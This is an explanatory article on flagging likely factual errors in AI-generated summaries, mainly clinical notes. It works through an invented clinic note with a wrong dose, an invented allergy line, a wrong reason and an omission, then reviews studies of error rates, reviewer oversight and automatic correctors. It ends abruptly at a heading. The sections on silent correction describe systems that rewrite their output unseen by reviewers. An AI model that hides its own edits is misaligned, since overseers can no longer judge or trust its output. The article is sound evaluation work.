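# Flagging possibly wrong facts in AI-generated summaries for human review

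## What a flag is and which errors it is meant to catch

A flag is a visible mark or message in an AI-generated summary that warns the reader that a particular statement may be wrong. It can be an underline beneath a dose, a coloured sentence or a comment in the margin. Flags exist because language models, the programs that write such summaries, sometimes add things that are not in the original document, and these additions read as smoothly as the rest. Hospitals use these programs to turn recorded visits into notes, and web browsers use them to shorten news articles. Someone then signs the note or acts on the shortened article. A flag shows that person where checking the original is most likely to reveal an error.

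In this research, the source is the document, transcript or record that the AI summarises. The detector, which can be part of the summariser or a separate program, picks out statements that the source does not seem to support. The span is the exact run of words that a flag marks.

### A clinic note with four errors

Consider an invented visit. A woman of 67 sees her doctor for a blood pressure review, and a program records the conversation and drafts the note. "This dry cough is driving me mad, it's every night," she says, and a little later, "I've been getting dizzy when I stand up." The doctor takes a reading, 146 over 84, and remarks that it is a bit high. Then the doctor turns to the cough: "That's the lisinopril. I'm stopping it because of the cough and putting you on losartan, 25 milligrams once a day. Come back in four weeks." Nobody mentions allergies. The program produces this:

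> Attended for blood pressure review. Reports a dry cough at night. No known drug allergies. Blood pressure 146/84. Stopped lisinopril because of raised blood pressure. Started losartan 50 mg once daily. Review in four weeks.

It reads like any other clinic note, but it has four errors. The dose of losartan is double what the doctor prescribed. The line about allergies has no basis in the conversation. The note gives blood pressure as the reason for changing the medicine, but the doctor changed it because of the cough. It also omits the dizziness, which matters more because blood pressure medicines can make people dizzy when they stand up.

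The dose, the allergy line and the reason for the change are unsupported claims, which the source contradicts or does not contain. Researchers usually call these hallucinations. The missing dizziness is an omission, something important in the source that the summary leaves out.

Suppose a detector gives each of the note's seven sentences a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. With a high threshold, it flags the dose and the allergy line, which are both wrong. Its precision (the share of flags that mark real errors) is 2 out of 2, and its recall (the share of real errors that it flags) is 2 out of 3, counting only the unsupported claims. With a lower threshold, it also flags the reason for the change, which is a real error, and the sentences about the cough and the follow-up visit, which are correct, so those two flags are false alarms. Recall rises to 3 out of 3 and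 precision drops to 3 out of 5. If the omitted dizziness also counts as an error, recall cannot rise above 3 out of 4 at any threshold, because the note has no sentence about dizziness to flag.

Recall can be measured for readers too. A doctor who skims the note, corrects the dose and signs has found one error out of four, a recall of 25%. The doctor may have seen flags on the dose and the allergy line and assumed that someone or something had checked the lisinopril sentence because it had no flag. That is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to treat the lack of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* uses the term for the more familiar form, in which people trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes.

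The base rate is how common errors are before anyone checks. In the clinic note it is 3 sentences in 7, far higher than in real notes, because the errors were added on purpose. Testers add these "seeded errors" to a summary so that they know which errors there are to find.

### Agreement with the source is not truth

A detector that compares a summary with its source cannot catch errors in the source. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) explicitly treated the article as ground truth when checking its summary.

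A statement can meet one standard and fail the other. If the woman in the example has no allergies, the line in her note is true but still unsupported, and a flag on it would be correct because nobody asked her. If a doctor misspeaks and prescribes the wrong dose, the note will repeat the wrong dose, and a detector working from the recording will have no mismatch to flag. HIT Consultant (2026) reports a related concern from Eyal Klang, who heads generative AI work at Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group. He said that current systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default." If an old record contains a mistake, a summary of that record can repeat the mistake and still be fully supported by its source.

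Sometimes a statement fails both tests. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes Wael Salloum of the clinical AI firm Mendel on summaries that listed "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies.

Whoever builds a detector also has to decide first what counts as the source, because that determines which lines are supported. If the source is only the recording, the allergy line is unsupported. But if it includes the patient's older records, and one of them documents that she has no allergies, the line is supported and flagging it is a false alarm.

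### Contradictions, additions, wrong links and omissions

Earlier research mostly sorted summaries into factual and not factual. Pagnoni and colleagues instead drew on linguistics to classify the kinds of mistakes summarisers make. Their example is a short passage about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US regulator, the FDA, approved in 2019, after the 2014 outbreak. A summary in which the FDA rejected the vaccine has a predicate error, meaning that the relation is wrong. Replacing the Ebola vaccine with a COVID-19 vaccine is an entity error, and moving the approval to 2014 is a circumstance error. Each of these errors occurs within a single statement.

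Two more categories cover errors in how statements connect. A coreference error is a pronoun, such as "they" or "it", that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. A discourse link error connects facts wrongly, for instance by putting the vaccine's clinical trials before the sequencing of the virus when they came after it. The last two categories cover statements that nobody can check against the source. An out-of-article error adds information missing from the passage, such as trials in China, and a grammatical error leaves a sentence too garbled to mean anything.

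For flagging, a coarser division is usually enough, and the clinic note has one of each kind.

| In the recording | In the note | Kind of error | Nearest FRANK category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losartan 25 mg once a day | Losartan 50 mg once daily | Contradiction | Entity error (wrong attribute) |
| Nothing about allergies | No known drug allergies | Addition | Out-of-article error |
| Doctor stops lisinopril because of the cough | Stopped lisinopril because of raised blood pressure | Wrong link between facts | Discourse link error |
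| Dizziness on standing | Nothing | Omission | None |

Wrong links are hard to spot because the facts they connect are true. The doctor did stop lisinopril and the blood pressure was raised, and only the "because" is false. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a similar case from their own company in *GauntletScore*. An AI-drafted message credited an attorney with an appellate decision that he had written about but never litigated. The attorney and the decision were both real, the sentence read naturally, and nobody checked the message before it went out.

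People find it easier to agree that a sentence is wrong than to agree on what kind of error it contains. Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 4,942 summary sentences. The annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the category of error was 0.39, even for sentences that all three considered wrong. A flag that names the kind of error can therefore probably be wrong in more ways than one that only marks where the error is.

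It can also be hard to tell which additions are errors, because a good summary rewords and condenses and, in medicine, often interprets. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the documentation company Augnito, describes a patient who reports burning stomach pain and antacid use, and whose note lists a likely peptic ulcer. Nobody said "ulcer" in the visit, but a clinician could reasonably infer it, so the paper counts the line as supported. If a patient reported no family history and the note lists a family history of diabetes, that is overreach and counts as a hallucination. The allergy line in the clinic note is also overreach, because "No known drug allergies" is a stock phrase that nothing in the conversation supports.

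FRANK has no category for omissions. Its annotators went through each summary sentence by sentence, and a missing fact doesn't appear in any of them. Flagging has the same difficulty, because a flag must mark a span of text and the note contains no words about dizziness. Marking the nearest sentence, about the cough, would cast doubt on something correct.

An omission can be marked in the source, where the missing words appear. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checking AI-written notes labelled hallucinations in the note and omissions in the transcript. Marks in the transcript only help a reader who has it open. An omission can also be flagged in a separate message beside the summary, such as "the patient also reported dizziness on standing". *CARE* (2026), a checking layer for medical summaries,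 has separate flags for omissions and hallucinations, and *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) also aims to bring both to a human checker's attention.

Detecting omissions also requires judging which information was important enough to keep, because every summary leaves out most of its source. Detecting unsupported claims does not require this judgement. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant, and two careful doctors could easily disagree about that.

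### What a flag is not

Several other kinds of warning or reassurance are easy to mistake for flags. The most common is a general disclaimer, such as "AI-generated, please check for accuracy" at the foot of every note. It is the same whether the note has four errors or none, so it gives the doctor no reason to check the dose before the blood pressure reading.

A confidence score for the whole text is more informative, since it varies from one summary to the next. The recording supports four of the clinic note's seven sentences, so a tool could print "57 percent supported" at the top. A doctor who saw that would know the note was bad but would still have to check all seven sentences to find the three unsupported ones.

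Citations are closer to flags, because they attach to single statements, but they only show where a statement supposedly comes from and don't warn that it may be wrong. A wrong statement can still have a plausible citation. The losartan sentence could link to the moment when the doctor prescribes losartan, and the dose would still be double. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well language models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. For most models, the quotes at least partly supported the vast majority of claims, but they fully supported substantially fewer. One of the paper's failure types is a claim that adds something the quote doesn't support. A reader can catch this by following the link, but a reader who only sees that a link exists may become more confident in the claim.

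In a silent correction, the system rewrites a suspect statement before the summary appears, without marking the change. If it correctly changes a dose from 50 mg to 25 mg, the doctor gets a correct note but never learns that there was a problem. The doctor also won't know if the system replaces a correct dose with a wrong one.

### How common the errors are

Asgari and colleagues had doctors check every sentence of AI-generated medical notes for hallucinations and omissions. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 mock primary care consultations, which produced 450 notes. They recruited 50 doctors for the review. Two reviewers compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47 percent) and marked 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in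 the transcripts (3.45 percent) as omissions.

Those percentages have different denominators, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Per note, they come to about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more often serious: 44 percent could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, against 16.7 percent of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that serious omissions still outnumbered serious hallucinations, 286 to 84. A system that can only mark words in the note would miss all the omissions.

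Of the hallucinations, 43 percent were fabrications, like the allergy line, and about 30 percent negated something clinically relevant. Another 10 percent gave wrong causes, like the reason for stopping lisinopril. The overall rate is an average across workflows with very different results. One workflow, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes, while another produced 3. The summariser was a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model, and the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

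A much higher figure comes from a summariser used in hospitals. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated Epic IP Insights, which is built into the hospitals' electronic records. They split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and ran an automatic detector over them. The detector flagged 11.79 percent of the claims, or about seven in an average summary of sixty.

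Yesil Science treats all of these detector flags as fabrications, which the evidence does not establish. The team had validated the detector against physicians on only 295 claims from five summaries, where the two agreed 96.95 percent of the time. If every disagreement was a false alarm, and the same held across the full set, roughly a quarter of the flags would be wrong. The remaining rate would still be several times the one Asgari and colleagues found. The tool also used, on average, only 5.8 percent of each patient's available notes. It is unclear how much important information the rest contained, but a doctor reading such a summary should expect omissions.

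Rates outside medicine are no lower. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of US news articles by the summarisers in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, and had a language model check each sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent were unverifiable. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3 percent, and Chrome the lowest, at 76.6 percent. The researchers also read 90 of the summaries themselves and found little outright invention. Most of the problems were loose wording or added background, and some of that background may well be true.

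Newer models have not solved the problem. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a checking system, cite the company Vectara's leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries of supplied documents. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent, all above the 5.6 percent of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

None of these figures transfers directly to another clinic or newsroom. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Some of that spread comes from different ways of counting. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reported a rate of 35.2 percent under a strictly literal rule and 9.1 percent for the same notes under a rule that allowed clinical inference. The rate affects how many flags a reviewer has to read. At the rate Asgari and colleagues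 measured, fewer than half of all notes would contain a hallucinated sentence, so a perfect detector would flag nothing in most of them. At the Mount Sinai rate, it would flag several errors in nearly every summary.

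## What reviewers miss when nothing is flagged

Most AI-drafted notes reach the doctor without any flags. The doctor reads the draft, changes whatever looks wrong and signs it. Flags are only worth adding if they reveal errors the doctor would otherwise miss, so their value depends on how many and what kinds of errors doctors catch without them.

### Additions and wrong abbreviations in an emergency department

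*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that measured this in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomised 153 children who were being discharged. Staff assembled one group's discharge documents from the usual templates. A language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other group's documents, and clinicians edited and signed them. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

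Clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were evidently reading them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions (82 percent) but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27 percent). Both rates are rough because there were so few errors of each kind, and the second could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 48 percent. Even so, the difference between them is too large for chance to explain.

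The most likely explanation is that an unsupported addition is easier to notice than a wrongly expanded abbreviation. A doctor who reads that a child's brother had the same rash can object at once that nobody mentioned a brother. A wrong expansion, however, replaces something true. Suppose the chart has "hx of CP", where CP means cerebral palsy, and the draft has "history of chest pain". The doctor expects a line about the child's history and finds a well-written one about a common complaint. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to remember the shorthand, which the draft no longer shows, and work out again what it meant. Opening the chart may not help, because "CP" fits both readings, and a doctor signing for a colleague may not know which one the colleague meant.

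By this reasoning, the wrong dose in the clinic note is harder to catch than it looks. Fifty milligrams is a common dose of losartan, and it appears where the doctor expects a dose. Raised blood pressure is also a sensible reason to change a blood pressure medicine. The added allergy line is such a familiar phrase that a doctor could easily read past it.

The trial also suggests where flags would help most. If the same rates held elsewhere, perfect flags on unsupported additions would help doctors correct at most 4 more errors in every 22, because they already remove the other 18. Perfect flags on wrong expansions could help them correct 16 more. A detector could therefore have high recall and still help very little if doctors would delete most of what it finds anyway.

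In the trial, assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential, and families in the two groups understood the discharge information about equally well. But the trial had only 58 AI-drafted records, so it could have found no serious errors even if they occur in up to about 5 percent of such records.

Yesil concludes from the heavy editing and the missed abbreviations that hospitals can't use the amount of editing as evidence of safety. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a study of notes drafted from recorded visits, supports this. It found that clinicians often changed names, medication doses and details of tests, which is encouraging for cases like the losartan patient's. But they also turned paragraphs into bullet lists, moved histories under other headings and cut repetition, so someone who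 only counts changed words can't tell a corrected dose from a change in layout.

### Patient messages that doctors sent with errors in them

Doctors can also miss errors that their medical knowledge should expose. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

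Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four others must have edited the message but left the error in.

Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that the good drafts contributed to doctors missing errors in the others. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no significant error, and people tend to pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. If so, a more accurate summariser would make fewer errors but might also leave doctors less likely to notice each one. Doctors already did poorly in this exercise, where more than one draft in five was faulty.

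The exercise may exaggerate the problem, because no real patient was waiting for an answer and the doctors had no history with the people in the messages. Replies also differ from summaries. A detector that compared the vaccination reply with the patient's question would find nothing to flag, because the error came from outdated guidance. The exercise is better evidence about how doctors read fluent drafts than about how many errors a flagging system could catch.

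### Less editing at NYU Langone

Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes, so errors left in an AI draft after doctors review it need to be compared with errors in what doctors write themselves. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They took 100 admissions from December 2023, each with a summary of the hospital stay written by the patient's own clinicians, and generated a second summary with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the summaries without knowing which came from the AI. For each patient, they had 10 minutes to read the record and 3 minutes to improve each summary.

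On average, the residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the clinicians' text. Eight senior doctors, also without knowing the texts' origin, then made 200 comparisons of the edited versions. They saw no difference in accuracy in 129, judged the clinicians' version more accurate in 52, and judged the AI version more accurate in 19. Most of the 52 differences favoring the clinicians were slight, and the senior doctors rated the AI versions as more complete.

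The senior doctors rated text that residents had already edited, so the inaccuracies they found had remained after a review. Becker's Hospital Review blurred this detail by reporting that they found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause. But the senior doctors never rated the unedited summaries, so the AI versions may have had more errors to begin with. Automation bias may not explain the smaller amount of editing either, because a draft that already covers the admission, treatment and discharge needs less work.

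Two features of the study probably made the AI text look worse than it would today. The older models could not process a whole record at once, so they worked from summaries of summaries, which frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need that workaround. The time limit was also tight, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have increased the number of errors residents let through. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note.

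After the study, the hospital linked every fact in its AI summaries to the clinical note behind it. A resident who doubts a date can now open the right note without searching through a week of records. But the links don't show which facts might be wrong, so the resident still has to doubt the date first. A resident with three minutes to check a summary of nearly 300 words will leave most links unopened. According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU Langone also planned to educate clinicians about the tool's errors and to run a randomised trial comparing doctors with and without the tool.

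### When a draft changes what the reviewer remembers

A doctor's memory of a visit is a useful check on the draft note only if reading the draft doesn't change that memory. If it doesn't, the doctor who prescribed the losartan and heard about the dizziness seems well placed to check the note, even without opening the recording.

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a faulty report can alter memory. Its 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report about it, which was accurate for some participants and contained misinformation for others. The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory of the incident. It also influenced how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the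 police.

Those participants had only read about the incident, but eyewitnesses are vulnerable too. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people watched a video of a robbery and then answered a chatbot's questions. One question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The chatbot's interviews increased false memories of the video. In *Slip Through the Chat*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 180 people read an article, and a chatbot had a similar effect when it slipped subtle falsehoods into a conversation about it.

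A doctor checking a draft note after an afternoon clinic might make the same mistake. If the draft lists 50 mg, that dose may feel familiar when the doctor tries to recall the visit, because the doctor has just read it. Agreement between the note and the doctor's memory would then be very weak evidence that the dose is correct. The effect may well be weaker in clinicians than in these volunteers, because a doctor who chose a low dose had a reason for it, whereas the volunteers were following other people's actions. None of these experiments tested clinicians checking notes about their own patients.

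Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards, having participants actively monitor the report for errors and having them watch body-camera footage, and both were largely effective. The closest equivalent for a clinic note is the recording of the visit, but few doctors will replay a whole visit to approve seven sentences. Listening to the ten seconds about losartan is more realistic, if something prompts the doctor to do it.

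The order of reading may also matter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people Amazon's AI summaries and customer reviews of products, and varied which came first. Whatever people read first anchored their opinion. Customer reviews could displace an anchor set by a summary, but summaries could not displace one set by reviews. People also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had swayed them. Forming an opinion of a product is very different from checking a dose of medicine, but the result gives some reason to think that a reviewer who reads the draft first can still overcome its influence by reading the source.

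### The case for relying on review

Reviewers miss a lot, but the drafts would be much worse without them. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, in which seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Specialists who didn't know how each document had been produced rated the edited drafts higher than the doctors' own writing in most areas of quality, and they rated the unedited drafts lowest.

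Editing an AI draft can make it less complete. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors worked through 50 cases. On a five-point scale, AI drafts that the doctors had edited scored 4.38 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for notes they had written themselves. But the edited drafts scored 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited ones, so the doctors seem to have cut some material that the raters wanted to keep. They were also unlikely to add what the AI had left out, because omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot, as *For the record* points out.

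The strongest case for ordinary review in live use comes from a pilot at Stanford Health Care. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received AI drafts by email every morning for ten weeks and were free to ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* adds that the doctors used AI text in 57 percent of 384 discharges. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They rated 88 of the 100 as having no potential for harm even if left unedited.

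They considered only one summary likely to cause moderate harm. It recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

These results from real patients are encouraging, and the conditions were good because the doctors could reject a whole draft and the drafts carried citations. But the error counts come from the doctors whose reviewing is in question, so an error that a doctor overlooked could not appear in that doctor's feedback. TechTarget quotes the researchers as saying that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but their count included only omissions that a physician had identified. The emergency department trial avoided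 this problem by counting the errors in the drafts separately and then checking which ones the clinicians had removed.

The Stanford doctors also overestimated how much time the tool saved. They thought it saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but the computer logs showed three minutes at best. Stanford's researchers think the doctors overestimated because checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. The doctors did report less burnout during the pilot, which is a real benefit, but a review that feels easy may also miss errors.

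## Choosing between a flag, a silent correction and leaving the claim out

If doctors overlook errors in a draft, a system could try to remove them before the doctors see it. Once a detector has marked a statement as unsupported, the system can rewrite it, delete it, or keep it with a flag. The options depend partly on what the source contains. In the clinic note, the system could change the losartan dose from 50 mg to 25 mg, because the doctor states the right dose in the recording. It could also change the reason for stopping lisinopril from raised blood pressure to the cough. But nobody in the recording mentions allergies, so the system has no information to correct that line and can only delete or flag it.

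### How automatic correctors work

An automatic corrector takes a source and a draft summary and produces a corrected summary. Training one requires many pairs of wrong and right summaries of the same document, and few such pairs exist. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, made their own by damaging good summaries. They took 287,227 CNN and Daily Mail articles with existing summaries, and in about 30 percent of the summaries they swapped a name, number, date or pronoun for another of the same type. In one summary, which reported that 100 passengers and crew had fallen ill on a cruise ship, they changed 100 to 95, the article's figure for passengers alone. They then trained BART, a language model that had already learned to restore garbled text, to recover the original summary from the damaged one and the article. It learned from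 the undamaged summaries to leave correct text alone.

This corrector writes out the whole summary again and has no separate detector. Wherever it copies the draft word for word, it has in effect accepted that part.

Cao and colleagues' correction model exactly restored 62 percent of the damaged summaries in the test set, but it did much worse on errors that summarisation models had actually made. In a set of 503 machine-written summaries that people had already checked, it repaired 11 of the 62 with errors. It also altered 39 of the 441 correct summaries and made 5 of them wrong, so the number of faulty summaries fell only from 62 to 56.

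Some of the alterations were harmless, such as expanding "Slager" to "Michael Slager", but others were not. The corrector changed a correct sentence about excitement over a new Dr. Seuss book into one about an older book. Another summary, of a report on a terrorist attack, had confused the 147 people killed with the 19 in critical condition. The corrector changed the total to 19 but kept the next phrase, so the new sentence described 19 people, "including 142 students". A reader would notice that something was wrong there, but the sentence about the older Dr. Seuss book reads almost as smoothly as the original.

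*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a more limited corrector that only replaces names, numbers and similar items. It scores how likely each item is to be wrong and, if the score passes a threshold, looks for the best replacement in the article sentences that most resemble the summary. It gave the right result for 91 percent of 3,000 test summaries, half of which the researchers had put errors into. On the same 62 faulty summaries that Cao's team used, it repaired at most 7. The researchers also trained a BART corrector for comparison, and the version that repaired the most summaries, 9, spoiled 7 others.

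In one case, the program failed to correct a summary that gave "Raymond", from the title of a television show, as the place where something had happened. It scored the word as an error but left it in because no replacement passed its second threshold. A reader would have had no warning, even though the program had detected the mistake.

In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues tried to make the training errors more realistic. They hid a phrase in a good summary, had a language model suggest replacements, and used those it ranked fifth to fifteenth, which fitted the sentence but were usually false. The corrector trained on these errors raised the scores of very short news summaries by about 31 points on average on one automatic measure of agreement with the source. The researchers acknowledge that such measures don't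 closely match human judgement.

The benefit also depended on how good the original summaries were. Among systems that wrote longer summaries, the weakest system's score rose from 29.7 to 48.0 when the corrector processed everything, while the best system's score fell from 93.1 to 90.3. When a summary is already good, the corrector has few errors to fix and can introduce new ones by changing correct statements.

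### Correctors in products and an editing tool

Microsoft offers a corrector in Azure AI Content Safety, a service for developers who build applications on language models. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes how it works. A detector compares the AI's text with the source documents. When it finds an unsupported sentence, a language model checks the sentence against the source and rewrites it. If the sentence has nothing to do with the source, the service may remove it. These changes happen before the user sees the text. According to the post, customers had asked what they could do with detected errors besides blocking them, and simple filtering could leave a text incoherent.

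Microsoft's documentation, *Groundedness detection*, says the correction feature is still in preview and lists reducing manual review among its uses. The service returns the corrected text to the developer's application, so the developer decides whether the reader learns of the change. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* adds that Microsoft promises only closer agreement with the source documents, not perfect results.

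The documentation illustrates the feature with examples, not success rates. In one example, a medical summary has the patient's name as Kevin, the source has Jane, and the service changes Kevin to Jane. Jane is the right name, but the wrong name can also mean that a system has mixed up two patients' records. Other lines in the summary might then belong to Kevin too, and the correction would remove the clearest sign of the mix-up.

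In another example, someone asks a customer support chatbot for the current interest rate. The chatbot answers 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected sentence is "The interest rate is 4.5%." It matches the number in the source but omits the date, so a reader in 2026 would have no reason to suspect that the rate was old.

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence about what silent edits would do. It describes a program that marks unsupported words in a summary, proposes a deletion or replacement, and lets the user accept or reject it. People judged its proposals on summaries of news articles, clinical conversations and Reddit posts. They accepted 78 percent of the replacements, so a silent version would also have made the 22 percent they did not accept. The acceptance rate was 89 percent for clinical conversations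 and 60 percent for Reddit posts. The samples were probably small, since 43 out of 55 gives the overall figure of 78.18 percent.

For many of the rejected replacements, the tool had probably found a real error but proposed the wrong fix, since about 95 percent of the words it marked were wrong. A flag would have been useful in those cases, while a silent correction would have replaced one error with another.

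Krishna and colleagues had trained that version of the tool specifically for the task. When they gave the job to GPT-4 with only four worked examples, it found about as many of the wrong words but edited far too much. Only 28.5 percent of the words it removed or replaced were wrong, and its edits added 8.8 percent more words to the summaries. In a 100-word summary, it would remove fewer than two wrong words and about four correct ones, and add nearly nine new words. Reviewers could reject these edits, but if GPT-4 had made them silently, readers would have received a substantially rewritten summary with no sign of which parts were new.

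The models in these experiments are old. Current ones would probably write better replacements and make fewer needless changes, but they also write better summaries, so a corrector has fewer errors to repair.

### When flags leave fewer errors

Suppose a clinic's AI-drafted notes contain 1,000 factual claims, of which 40 are wrong. A detector marks 24 of the wrong claims, along with 19 correct ones. A silent corrector then works through all 43. It fixes about 19 of the 24 wrong claims (80 percent) and introduces errors into about 5 of the 19 correct ones (a quarter). The notes now contain about 26 errors, down from 40: the 16 that the detector missed, about 5 that the corrector failed to fix and about 5 that it introduced.

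Suppose the system flags the same 43 claims but changes nothing. All 40 errors remain if readers ignore every flag, and 16 remain if they fix every flagged error. Readers have to fix more than about 60 percent of the 24 flagged errors to end up with fewer errors than the silent corrector leaves.

The general rule is short. Let E be the number of errors that the detector marks and F the number of its false alarms. Let c be the share of marked errors that the corrector repairs, and s the share of false alarms that it spoils. Flags leave fewer errors when readers fix a share of the flagged errors greater than

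c − s × F/E

With the numbers above, that is 0.8 − 0.25 × 19/24, or 0.60. Errors the detector misses don't affect the result, because they remain either way. The table changes one feature of the case at a time.

| Case | Errors left by silent correction | Share of flagged errors readers must fix to match it |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 26 | 60% |
| The corrector spoils 5% of false alarms instead of 25% | 22 | 76% |
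| The corrector repairs 50% of marked errors instead of 80% | 33 | 30% |
| Only 10 claims are wrong; the detector marks 6 of them and 20 correct ones | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the detector and the corrector are about as good as before, but the summariser makes a quarter as many errors. The corrector repairs about five errors and creates about five, so the clinic gains nothing from it. The same thing happened with the best summariser in Balachandran's experiment. As summarisers improve, a silent corrector has to introduce far fewer errors to avoid doing harm. In this row, flags would do better than silent correction if readers acted on any of them, although only 6 in 26 would be right and readers might soon stop checking them.

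In an older test by Cao and colleagues, an automatic corrector altered 19 faulty summaries and 39 correct ones, for a net gain of 6 correct summaries. If a system had flagged those 58 summaries instead, readers could have matched that gain by fixing 6 of the 19 faulty ones, or 32 percent.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date for the follow-up visit. It also assumes that readers never catch an unflagged error and never change a correct claim because it was flagged. The last assumption favors flags. If readers wrongly changed 10 percent of the false alarms, they would have to fix 68 percent of the flagged errors to match the corrector. Flags might also make readers less careful with unflagged claims, which would raise that figure further.

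### What readers know that the source doesn't

The best argument for flags is that the reader may have information that the recording and the detector lack. A doctor who has treated the woman for ten years may know that she has no allergies and would keep the line, while a doctor who doesn't know could ask her before she leaves. Deleting the line would prevent both. The argument is much weaker for people reading summaries of documents they have never seen. Someone reading a news summary in a web browser usually knows less about the story than the article contains, and many readers will not open the article to check a flag.

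Flags also leave the original wording in view. If the detector wrongly flags a correct dose, the doctor still sees that dose, whereas a silent corrector might replace it with a wrong one. The doctor would then see neither a mark nor the original dose, and might trust the note more because the system had supposedly checked it. A doctor in a hurry may well "fix" a flagged dose that was right, but they can at least compare it with the recording first.

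A third consideration is what people learn about the summariser. If the clinic's doctors see a few wrong doses every week, they will read doses more carefully, and someone will probably complain to the vendor. Silent correction makes the summariser look much better than it is. The clinic could log the corrections, which would give its managers a good idea of the error rate without interrupting anyone. The log is worth keeping, but it doesn't help the doctor who signs the notes unless the managers pass the numbers on. It also wouldn't have helped with Kevin and Jane, where someone needed to know about the wrong name while reading that summary.

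### Busy readers and trivial fixes

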